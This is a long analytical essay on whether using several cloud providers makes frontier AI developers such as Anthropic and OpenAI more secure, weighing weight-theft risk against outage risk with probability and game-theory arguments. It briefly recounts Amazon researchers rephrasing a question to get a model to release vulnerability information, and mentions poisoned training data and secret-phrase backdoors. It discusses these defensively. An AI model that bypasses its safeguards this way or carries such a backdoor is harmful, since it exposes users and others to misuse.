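# Do Several Cloud Providers Make a Frontier AI Developer More Secure?

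## The claim, the objection and what has to be protected

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Both companies train and run their models on computers rented from several providers, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some people argue that using several providers makes a developer more secure. The usual reply is that every added provider is another place from which somebody can steal a model. Both sides can be right, because "secure" covers several things, and a second provider may improve one while damaging another.

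### Model weights and rented computers

A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, developers run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights until its answers improve. RAND (2024), an American research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why a thief would want the weights above all. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Whoever copies the finished weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The developer can't monitor how the copy is used or enforce its usage rules.

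The sums at stake have since grown. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its revenue in those six months was up 1,300 percent on a year earlier, which helps explain why it rents. Hardly any company could build data centers at that pace, and the providers already own the buildings and the chips. Anthropic has promised its cloud partners at least $475 billion in future purchases, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Reported totals vary, and Kahn's is as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Anthropic may come to rely less on renting, since *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the same prospectus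 includes plans for the company's own data centers.

Training uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months and needs storage for the data and the developing weights. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, needs the full weights to be accessible to the chips at every site where the model runs. For both, the provider supplies more than processors. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, lists storage for the weights, the software that schedules the work, the account systems that control access, and the logs that a developer would search after a suspected break-in. So a provider may control both the machines that hold the weights and much of the evidence of a theft.

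Encryption protects stored files well enough, but chips ordinarily compute on unencrypted data. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. It matters even more where the cloud provider sells access to the model itself, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service.

### Four things to protect

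Security engineers usually divide their subject into confidentiality (nobody copies the model), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (it keeps running). Failures of the three differ in how easily they can be detected and reversed. SecurityWeek, covering RAND's framework in 2024, pointed out that an advanced attacker could copy the weights without altering the original, so nobody would know. Once the copy is out, nobody can recall it. A developer that discovers tampering can restore a clean version if it has one. An outage is obvious within minutes and is temporary.

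The standard list leaves out a fourth thing to protect, which is independence, the developer's freedom from a supplier's control. A provider might guard the weights perfectly and never drop a request, but still dictate prices, ration chips or demand concessions because the developer has no other supplier.

Published work on AI security covers these goods unevenly. RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, excluding integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as its objectives. Neither document treats independence as a separate aim.

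### The case for several providers

The claim that several providers make a developer more secure has three parts: the developer can leave a compromised provider, its security doesn't depend entirely on one vendor's staff or security culture, and no supplier can coerce it. Nobody seems to have defended all three together in print. The parts come from different sources, and the version below gives the best available argument for each.

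The first argument for using several providers is that they give the developer an exit. A developer with one provider, on learning that attackers are inside that provider's systems, can either shut down or keep running on machines it no longer trusts. A developer that already works elsewhere can move the load, remove its weights and credentials from the compromised provider, and carry on. The nearest thing to an official source for this argument is a control called "Diverse Supply Base" in the security catalog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Thiergart and colleagues adopt for AI. NIST's reasoning, which is mainly about availability, is that a buyer who has identified several suppliers is less likely to find replacements unavailable. Exit also helps integrity if the copy at the other provider is clean. It only partly protects confidentiality, because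 it prevents further theft but doesn't undo a theft that has already happened.

The argument that no vendor should be decisive draws on the same control, in which NIST says that diverse sources "can reduce the impact of a supply chain event or compromise". If a developer uses only one provider, everything it runs depends on that company's patching habits, hiring and internal politics. Spreading the work across several providers protects availability and integrity fairly directly, because a careless vendor endangers only the part it hosts.

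Whether using several vendors protects confidentiality depends on how the developer arranges them. Following a US National Security Agency rule, Thiergart and colleagues call for two network encryptors from different suppliers, placed in series on links between sites. An attacker then has to defeat both products. But if two providers each hold the same weights, an attacker can target either one. The case for several providers is stronger if the developer keeps different models at different providers, because a break-in then exposes only some of them.

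The leverage argument is that having several providers makes a developer more independent. A sole supplier can threaten to cut off or slow a developer, but the threat is weaker if the developer can get the same computing elsewhere. RAND gives some reason to think this is a security matter as well as a commercial one. It lists "organizational leverage attacks" with bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights through people, and it asks developers to vet investors and others in positions of influence at its second-highest level of protection.

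Amazon's dealings with Anthropic give grounds for this worry. Amazon provides cloud services to Anthropic, has invested some $8 billion in it, with up to $25 billion more committed, and sells rival models. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, recounts media reports from June 2026 that Amazon researchers, by rephrasing a question, got Anthropic's new Fable model to give out information on software vulnerabilities, and that Amazon took the finding to the White House. An export control followed, and Anthropic took two models offline. According to some reports, Amazon went to Anthropic first.

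The episode is weaker evidence for the leverage argument than it looks, though. According to these accounts, Amazon tested a model that Anthropic had already released and did not use any power it had as Anthropic's cloud provider, so a second or third provider would have made no difference. The episode does show that a supplier's interests can diverge sharply from its customer's. Buyers of AI draw a similar lesson about their own position. After its quarrel with Anthropic, the US Department of War announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

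### The attack-surface objection

An attack surface is all the places, people and systems through which an attacker could get in. Each provider that holds the weights adds buildings, technicians, administrator accounts and software to it, and one failure anywhere is enough to breach confidentiality. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." RAND's urgent priorities include centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It also lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route that works even against a developer whose security is otherwise comprehensive.

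Thiergart and colleagues endorse diverse suppliers but still want the weights tightly confined. Their design keeps each "weight enclave", the isolated network where systems access the weights directly, within a single physical facility, though there may be several enclaves. They ask for diversity in the supply of components and services, "where feasible", but do not recommend placing more copies with more companies to make the weights safer.

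Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, put the objection most sharply, writing that a developer's weight security "is at most as good as its compute providers' security". The post concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public set of safety commitments in which the company promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, among others. Habryka inferred from the many cloud regions offering Claude that the weights sit in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. A senior executive at any of those companies could order a team to take them, and that team would have nearly unlimited physical access to the machines, which makes them extremely hard to defend.

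Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic on Twitter thought even that was far too high, because executives would be risking prison and permanent damage to the company.

This argument concerns how each provider limits a developer's security, and it does little to settle how many providers there should be. But if every provider holds the same weights, the developer can be no more secure than its weakest provider, so adding a weaker one leaves it worse off however good the others are. Habryka applied this reasoning in a postscript when Anthropic added Microsoft. He suspected that a wider set of attackers could now succeed, but admitted to very little confidence about it.

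Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extends the same protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that he thought the policy excluded the scenario anyway, since it set aside sophisticated insiders. An insider is someone whose job gives them access that outsiders lack, and Habryka objected that nobody outside Anthropic would take the word to cover a provider's employees. Habryka estimated that the wider reading covers 2,000 to 3,000 people and the narrow one 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to weights, and Habryka answered that access to the machines is what matters. The dispute is partly over wording, but it affects any estimate of how much risk a new provider adds.

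The objection applies to confidentiality, and to integrity to the extent that each new site is also a place to tamper. It does not affect the arguments about availability and independence. Anyone who says that using several providers is "more secure" or "less secure", without saying in what respect, has decided, perhaps without noticing, which of these matters most.

### The reasons developers give

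Anthropic does not list protection from theft among its reasons for using several platforms. When Anthropic (2026) announced a large new order of Google's chips in April, it cited extraordinary customer demand, the ability to match each job to the chip that suits it, better performance, and "greater resilience for customers who depend on Claude for critical work". Resilience is part of security, but here it means availability. A buyer this large also has an obvious interest in price, though the announcement does not mention it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an outside analyst similarly credits the spread of providers with giving Anthropic more room for error on capacity.

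Using several providers can make a developer more secure even if it chose them for other reasons. But those reasons mean we cannot assume that it chose them with theft in mind. Scarcity may even weaken security. The Atlantic Council warns that a shortage of AI computing may lead organizations to put rapid access ahead of security requirements, and that newer AI-focused providers may lack the mature security operations of established ones.

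### RAND's five security levels

Whether a developer is secure also depends on who is attacking. The scale used in most of this debate comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones running completely untargeted attacks |
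| SL2 | Professional opportunists: capable individuals and groups making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organizations, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

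RAND lists minimum measures for each level. Cloud data centers meet the physical requirement at SL1, and RAND notes that small efforts gain protection just by using a modern provider. At SL3, the security of a developer's supply chain must match the developer's own, which implies that every provider holding the weights must meet that standard. SL4 adds confidential computing. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, a level RAND considered out of reach in 2024.

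The experts agreed closely about the least capable attackers but hardly at all about the most capable. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Later work has extended the scale without replacing it. Thiergart and colleagues add detail to SL5, describing an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with years to spend and up to $1 billion. The task force behind their draft wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to the same end. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets up a parallel five-level scale for research know-how, which, unlike a file of weights, a developer cannot lock in one place. The 2024 levels measure only protection against theft, so a developer could reach SL4 and still depend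 entirely on one supplier.

### Questions for a judge of the claim

A board member, regulator or large customer judging the claim for a particular developer has to answer these questions, and the early answers feed the later ones:

1. Which providers hold which of the developer's models?
2. How much does each added provider raise the chance of theft, and how much does it lower the chance that everything stops at once?
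3. Which weaknesses do the providers have in common, so that a single fault or event could hit several of them?
4. Could the developer leave a compromised provider, and how quickly could it remove the weights and credentials there?
5. Does one vendor's staff or security culture still decide the outcome?
6. Do suppliers have less power over the developer than a sole supplier would?
7. Which protections does the developer run at every provider, and which attackers would they stop?

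## Establishing which providers hold which models

A list of a developer's contracts does not show where its model weights are. Some listed companies never handle a model, and others will deliver nothing until 2028. The list may also be incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and found that Akamai, a cloud and content-delivery company, has a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion that the prospectus does not mention.

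Anyone judging a developer's security therefore needs an inventory of the copies of its models. For each copy, it should list the model, the company whose machines hold it, the company whose software runs it, and the people who can duplicate or delete it.

### Four ways a provider can hold a model

In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents machines and operates them itself. OpenAI (2025) announced such a contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in November 2025, for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that it planned to use both to run ChatGPT and to train new models. OpenAI decides which weights to load there, how many copies to make and when to delete them. Amazon owns the machines and supplies the underlying storage and account systems, so its staff may be able to access copies of the weights that they have no permission to use.

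A provider-run service puts the provider between the developer and the customer. Businesses can buy Claude from Amazon through Bedrock, from Google through Vertex AI, or from Microsoft through Foundry. The provider then controls the software that receives each request. Control of the weights is harder to establish, because there are at least three ways to build such a service:

- The developer loads the weights into its own account in the provider's cloud, where it can read the access records and delete the files.
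- The developer hands the weights over to accounts that belong to the provider. The provider's administrators then look after a copy that the developer may be unable to inspect.
- The provider only takes the order, and passes each request to machines that the developer runs elsewhere. The service then adds no copy at all.

The companies' announcements do not establish which of these applies to Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry, and the answer could differ between Claude and OpenAI's models within one service. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried 2026) provides some evidence about where the machines are. It reports that when OpenAI's models came to Amazon, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said customers had long wanted to run them where their applications and data already were. His remark would make little sense as a selling point if every request left Amazon's data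 centers, so it suggests that the weights are in Amazon's buildings. It does not show whose account they are in.

Jason Clinton's assurance that Anthropic extends the same protections to every cloud doesn't answer the question either, because a developer can require protections in an account it doesn't control. A board member or regulator should ask for a written answer for each service and compare it with the provider's security documentation.

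A provider's catalog can also mislead by listing models that don't belong in the inventory. Amazon was already offering OpenAI models on Bedrock in 2025, but those were open-weight models, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needs to steal them.

Several companies can own different parts of a site built for one developer. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct, and Forlini describes it as an attempt to depend less on cloud companies that compete with Anthropic. Outside partners find the land, power and buildings and then manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing. Another company may own the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan by two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, to raise roughly $36 billion in debt for a special company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The sites are reportedly in New York, Texas,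 Louisiana and Indiana.

In such a chain, the risk of theft depends most on the company that manages the building, because its staff can physically reach the machines. The company that owns the chips may never send anybody there. The phrase "its own data centers" therefore overstates Anthropic's control. Anthropic may have more say over the design, but an outside company still runs the site, possibly one with less experience than Amazon or Google.

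The fourth arrangement is a license to the model itself, as Microsoft has with OpenAI. Under terms published in April, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). It is unclear from the published summary whether Microsoft has separate copies of the weights. But a company entitled to build products on a model would normally need such copies, so it is safer to assume that Microsoft has them and that its own staff administer them.

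| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | Who controls the software | Who controls the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity the developer rents and operates | Provider | Developer runs the model; provider runs the systems underneath | Developer, though provider staff may have physical access |
| Provider-run service | Usually the provider | Provider runs the service that customers use | Depends on whose account holds the weights |
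| Site built for one developer | Whoever manages the site; owner and landlord may be other companies | Mostly the developer | Developer, though the site's staff have physical access |
| License to the model | License holder | License holder | License holder, within the terms of the license |

One company can appear in several rows. Microsoft rents machines to OpenAI, sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and holds the license. Amazon rents machines to OpenAI and sells its models. Google has agreed to sell the models, and Oracle supplies capacity. These four companies therefore have seven arrangements with OpenAI. If OpenAI put the same model into all seven, anyone assessing security would need to determine who could copy it under each one.

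A single arrangement can also cover many buildings. Project Rainier, a cluster Anthropic and Amazon work on together, has hundreds of thousands of chips across several US data centers.

### How OpenAI moved beyond Azure

OpenAI's exclusive partnership with Microsoft began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Under it, Azure was OpenAI's only cloud. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, the first chance to supply whatever OpenAI needed (Microsoft, 2025). It also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, "primarily for research and training of models".

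Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's intellectual property and its exclusivity on OpenAI's APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use the models. OpenAI could therefore train its models with several cloud providers well before it could sell them through providers other than Microsoft.

The right of first refusal ended in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The AWS contract followed in November. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon and a strategic partnership. Microsoft and OpenAI responded with a joint statement that nothing in the announcement changed the terms between them.

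Those terms changed two months later, in April 2026. OpenAI can now serve all its products from any cloud, though the products still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive.

OpenAI then began selling its main models through Amazon in April. On October 21 it announced that Google Cloud would sell them too, with general availability planned within weeks. In about six months, OpenAI had gone from selling these models through one large cloud to having agreements with all three.

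### How Anthropic came to use several kinds of chip

Anthropic was splitting its work across competing chips before OpenAI left Azure. In October 2025, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Anthropic's teams had seen good value from TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips, "for several years". In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would use up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. It said its strategy was to use TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner.

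Anthropic added Azure a month later. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure as Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a deal for several more gigawatts of TPUs, arriving from 2027. It made a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, and now also uses AMD's chips.

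Anthropic assigns jobs to different chips at different providers, partly to save money. It does this with its own software, which took years to build and which Forlini calls an "intelligent router of sorts." Because Anthropic may be able to move a model to another cloud without signing a new contract, an inventory of which providers hold which models could be out of date within a month. A judge should therefore ask how the developer keeps its own list current.

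### Anthropic's providers in December 2026

The amended prospectus of November 10 puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of that, or less than 8 percent, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The rest is for later years, and some of it is for machines that nobody has installed yet.

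Some of those machines may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments in the previous version either came with a right to end the contract or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or buildings. For example, $34.9 billion promised to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility.

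The table combines figures from several versions of the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments for the three big clouds, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the SpaceX terms. The figure for two smaller clouds comes from an October draft, as reported in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rows may overlap, so adding them would not give a reliable total.

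| Provider | Arrangement and chips | Size and length | Unclear or not public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Rented capacity, mainly Trainium; Bedrock | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Whose accounts hold the weights in Bedrock | Sean |
| Google | Rented capacity, TPUs; Vertex AI | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Whose accounts hold the weights in Vertex AI | Sean |
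| Google and others | Further TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion, for delivery 2028 to 2031 | Which company will run which site | Zinner |
| Microsoft | Rented capacity, GPUs; Foundry | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Whose accounts hold the weights in Foundry | Sean |
| SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary | Rented capacity, Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Which models run there | Zinner |
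| Anthropic Direct partners | Dedicated sites, leased chips | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Who manages each site | Forlini |
| Nscale and Lambda | Computing capacity | Up to $86 billion, partly conditional | How much they will deliver | Parekh |
| Akamai | Computing capacity | About $11.6 billion over seven years | Whether it will hold any weights | Cape Fear Advisors |
| CoreWeave | Computing capacity | No figure in either company's SEC filings | Size of the contract | Cape Fear Advisors |

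Contract totals are a poor guide to where the computing happens now. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together come to about $34 billion a year when spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should exceed that, reaching about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

SpaceX may already have been Anthropic's largest provider in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity from a provider it did not name. SpaceX reported almost exactly $5.0 billion of revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If that is right, about half of Anthropic's spending went to a company it first signed a deal with in May. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's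 chips, because Anthropic pays much more for short-term capacity than for comparable capacity under its long contracts.

SpaceX could also stop being a provider quickly, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. A judge who relied on the contract totals would have ranked SpaceX roughly level with Google and Amazon, and might have missed how much Anthropic uses it and how soon the arrangement could end.

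Anthropic doesn't say publicly how it divides training and inference among these companies. It says it both trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so no kind of chip is reserved for one purpose. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research and development took most of the company's total computing bill in the first half of 2026, and serving customers took less than a third.

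The division matters because a site that answers customers' requests holds a finished model, while a site that trains a new one holds weights that may be months from release and perhaps more valuable to a rival. Research machines may also run small experiments whose theft would do little harm. Much of Anthropic's rented capacity could therefore hold none of what a thief would most want, but outsiders can't tell which part.

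### OpenAI's providers in December 2026

Less is public about OpenAI. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*) and had published no prospectus by mid-November. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a running count of signed contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion at face value, the best figure available. It notes that most of those contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

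Oracle's share comes from Stargate, a data-center program that OpenAI runs with partners including Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. index.vn reports that Amazon's original $38 billion contract grew by $100 billion in February, which brings it to $138 billion. AIStockWire's figures give the same total, since it counts $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together, of which $110 billion is Anthropic's. The newest deal in the table, reported by Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, is with TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AMD's chips.

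| Provider | Arrangement and chips | Size and length | Unclear or not public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rented capacity for products and training; sales through Azure; license through 2032 | $250 billion, agreed October 2025 | Whether Microsoft has separate copies of the weights | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Oracle | Stargate capacity | About $300 billion | How much is for training | AIStockWire |
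| Amazon | Rented capacity, Nvidia GB200 and GB300, for training and inference; Bedrock | $38 billion over seven years, then a reported $100 billion more over eight | Whose accounts hold the weights in Bedrock | OpenAI; index.vn |
| Google | Provider-run service, announced October 2026 | No purchase commitment announced | Where the models run, and in whose accounts | Fried |
| TensorWave | AMD MI455X chips | 457 megawatts over six years | Which models will run there | Dina |

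Subtracting Oracle's, Microsoft's and Amazon's shares from AIStockWire's total leaves about $42 billion for other suppliers. Those suppliers receive only 6 percent of the money but could easily make up half the list, and a thief needs access to only one supplier. AIStockWire made its count two days before the TensorWave report, so the $42 billion probably doesn't include that deal.

OpenAI's spending plans cannot replace a list of its contracts. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the spending OpenAI told investors to expect rose by $256 billion between February and July. Such a plan can include machines that OpenAI has not ordered, from companies it has not chosen.

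### Finding the missing names

The public record identifies most of the large providers for both developers, but not which models each provider holds. Neither company publishes which sites hold its models, which versions are at each site or how many copies there are. Publishing this information would also help a thief, so there is good reason to keep it secret, but a regulator or board member can ask to see it in confidence.

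A customer without that access can learn something from suppliers' filings, though how much depends on the supplier's size. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named. Companies for which Anthropic is a very large customer tended to name it. Akamai did, and its contract with Anthropic averages about $1.66 billion a year, or 39 percent of Akamai's annual revenue. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year, but that is only about 4 percent of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, whose filings refer to "a private company". So if a giant provider's filings don't mention a developer, that is hardly evidence that the provider has none of the developer's models.

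## Working out how each added provider changes the risk

Once an assessor knows which providers hold a model, they can calculate how much each one changes two risks. Each provider adds to the chance of theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. It also reduces the chance that everything stops at once, because the developer can keep running as long as one provider does.

### The arithmetic of theft and outages

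Let p be the chance that somebody steals the weights from a particular provider within a year. The weights stay secret only if every provider holding them keeps them safe, so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Let q be the chance that a provider has a long outage within the year. The developer loses its service entirely only if all of them fail, and the chance of that is:

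q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Both formulas assume that providers fail independently, although one fault can sometimes affect several at once. The table uses made-up values, with p at 2 percent and q at 5 percent for every provider.

| Providers holding the weights | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that all have a long outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.0006%, or about 6 in a million |

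The last column slightly overstates the danger, since everything would stop only if the outages overlapped. The 2 percent is in line with Habryka's disputed guess of 6 percent for three large providers, or about 2 percent each, though his guess covers only attempts by the providers themselves.

Most of the benefit comes from the second provider, which cuts the chance of a total outage by 4.75 percentage points. It also adds about 2 points to the chance of theft, so a second provider is worth adding if a theft would be less than about 2.4 times as bad as a total outage. The third provider adds almost as much theft risk as the second but removes only 0.24 points of outage risk. A total outage would have to be about eight times as bad as a theft to justify the third provider on these risks alone, and about 160 times as bad to justify the fourth. Hardly any developer would rank them that way,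 because a theft, unlike an outage, can't be undone. A developer would need another reason to add a third or fourth provider, such as capacity or independence.

Capacity matters because one surviving provider could rarely carry the whole load. If the developer needs three of its four providers to serve its customers properly, it has a 1.4 percent chance of falling short because two or more have a long outage. That is lower than the 5 percent chance with a single provider, but far higher than the 6 in a million chance that all four are out at once. Smaller disruptions also become more common, since the chance that at least one of the four has a long outage is 18.5 percent.

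Differences in security between providers affect the risk more than the number of providers does. Three providers that each carry a 1 percent chance of theft give a combined chance of 3.0 percent. Adding a fourth with a 10 percent chance raises the total to 12.7 percent, more than quadrupling the risk. Even if the first three eliminated their own risk entirely, the total would still be 10 percent.

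The theft formula applies to one model at a time, so a developer that uses four providers but keeps its newest model at only two of them faces a 4.0 percent chance of having that model stolen. The formula also leaves out the developer's own offices and staff. If thieves have a 10 percent chance of getting the weights directly from the developer, going from one provider to four raises the total risk of theft from 11.8 to 17.0 percent. The increase is still large, but this developer would do better to start with its own security.

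### Weakest links and best shots

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes the same contrast in economics, for goods that a whole community shares, such as flood protection. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level everyone gets, while under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Keeping copies of the weights secret is close to a weakest-link problem, and keeping a service running is close to a best-shot problem.

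Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems. In its model, each participant chooses how much effort to spend on security, bears a cost for each unit of effort, and benefits if the system holds. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the participant with the smallest benefit relative to its cost sets the level for everybody. If participants' costs differ, adding more participants makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with high costs. If the participants are identical, adding more does not change reliability.

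That second result seems to contradict the table, where four identical providers are nearly four times as risky as one, because the two methods assume different attackers. Varian's model makes reliability depend only on the lowest effort, as if the attacker always chose the easiest target and learned nothing by trying the others. The multiplication treats each provider as an independent chance of a breach. Real attackers fall between the two, so the true figure for four equal providers probably lies between 2 and 7.8 percent. With one weak provider, the two methods give similar figures, 10 and 12.7 percent. A judge who is short of time should therefore look for the weakest provider before considering how many there are.

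The weakest provider needn't be the smallest. In a theft, the developer would lose its most valuable asset, while the provider would lose some reputation and perhaps a customer, so providers generally have less reason to spend on protection than the developer would like. But some have more reason than others. Relative to revenue, Anthropic is a far bigger customer for Akamai than for Google, so Akamai has more to lose from a scandal, but Google probably pays less for each unit of security. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger.

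Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, making a party pay for every failure does not generally produce the right amount of care. A negligence rule, which sets a required level of care and makes a party pay only if it falls below that level, can do so. This suggests that a developer should put the same minimum standard into every contract and check that each provider meets it. Money spent on far stronger protection at one provider is mostly wasted if another holds the same weights under a looser contract.

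Varian also models a contest between a defender and an attacker, comparing each side's costs with what it stands to lose or gain. If the defender's costs are lower on this measure, it spends just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise, the defender has to spend all it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. A government that values a frontier model at billions of dollars could easily put a developer in the second situation, whether the developer uses one provider or six.

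### Using several providers to catch tampering

Adding providers affects integrity in two opposing ways, so neither formula applies. Every extra site is another place to tamper, but the developer can also compare results between sites. If two providers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. With three, the developer can go with the majority. Suppose each provider independently gives a wrong result 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong at once is about 0.03 percent, and the majority is wrong only if their wrong results also match.

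Such a comparison would catch altered weights at one site, faulty chips, or a provider-run service that quietly substituted a cheaper version of the model. It would miss any problem introduced before the developer sent out the copies. If somebody poisoned the training data, all three providers would run the same damaged model and their outputs would match. It could also miss a backdoor at one site that responds only to a secret phrase, unless a test prompt happened to contain that phrase.

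Language models make the comparison harder because they choose their words partly at random, so two unaltered copies will answer the same prompt differently. The developer has to compare many answers statistically. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of AI services, describes a method called model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers plausibly came from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4 percent, so it missed a typical distortion almost a quarter of the time. The test doesn't require the provider's cooperation, but it does require sample answers from a copy known to be good, which a developer has. Repeating one request in a thousand at two other providers would add only 0.2 percent to the computing bill.

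A developer needs only one provider to detect tampering with stored weights. It can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If it keeps the hash somewhere safe, it can check the file against it later. A second provider helps by supplying a clean replacement if the file has been altered.

Training is much harder to check. A developer could train the same model at two providers and compare the results, but that would be prohibitively expensive. Doing all its research computing twice would have cost Anthropic roughly another $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, at a time when chips are scarce. The comparison also might not prove much, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. These small differences grow over weeks of training, so two runs can end with different weights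 even if nobody tampered with either.

Spot checks are cheaper. The developer saves the model's state at intervals, picks some of the stretches between saves at random, repeats them elsewhere on the same kind of chip, and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If an attacker interfered with 1 percent of the stretches, repeating 100 of them would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that was altered. An attacker who needed only one brief change would probably escape detection.

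### Splitting a secret between providers

So far, every provider has held a complete copy, so each added provider is another place to steal it from. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses the same problem for cryptographic keys. An accident can destroy a key kept in one place, but keeping several copies makes theft more likely. Shamir's solution was to divide the key into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

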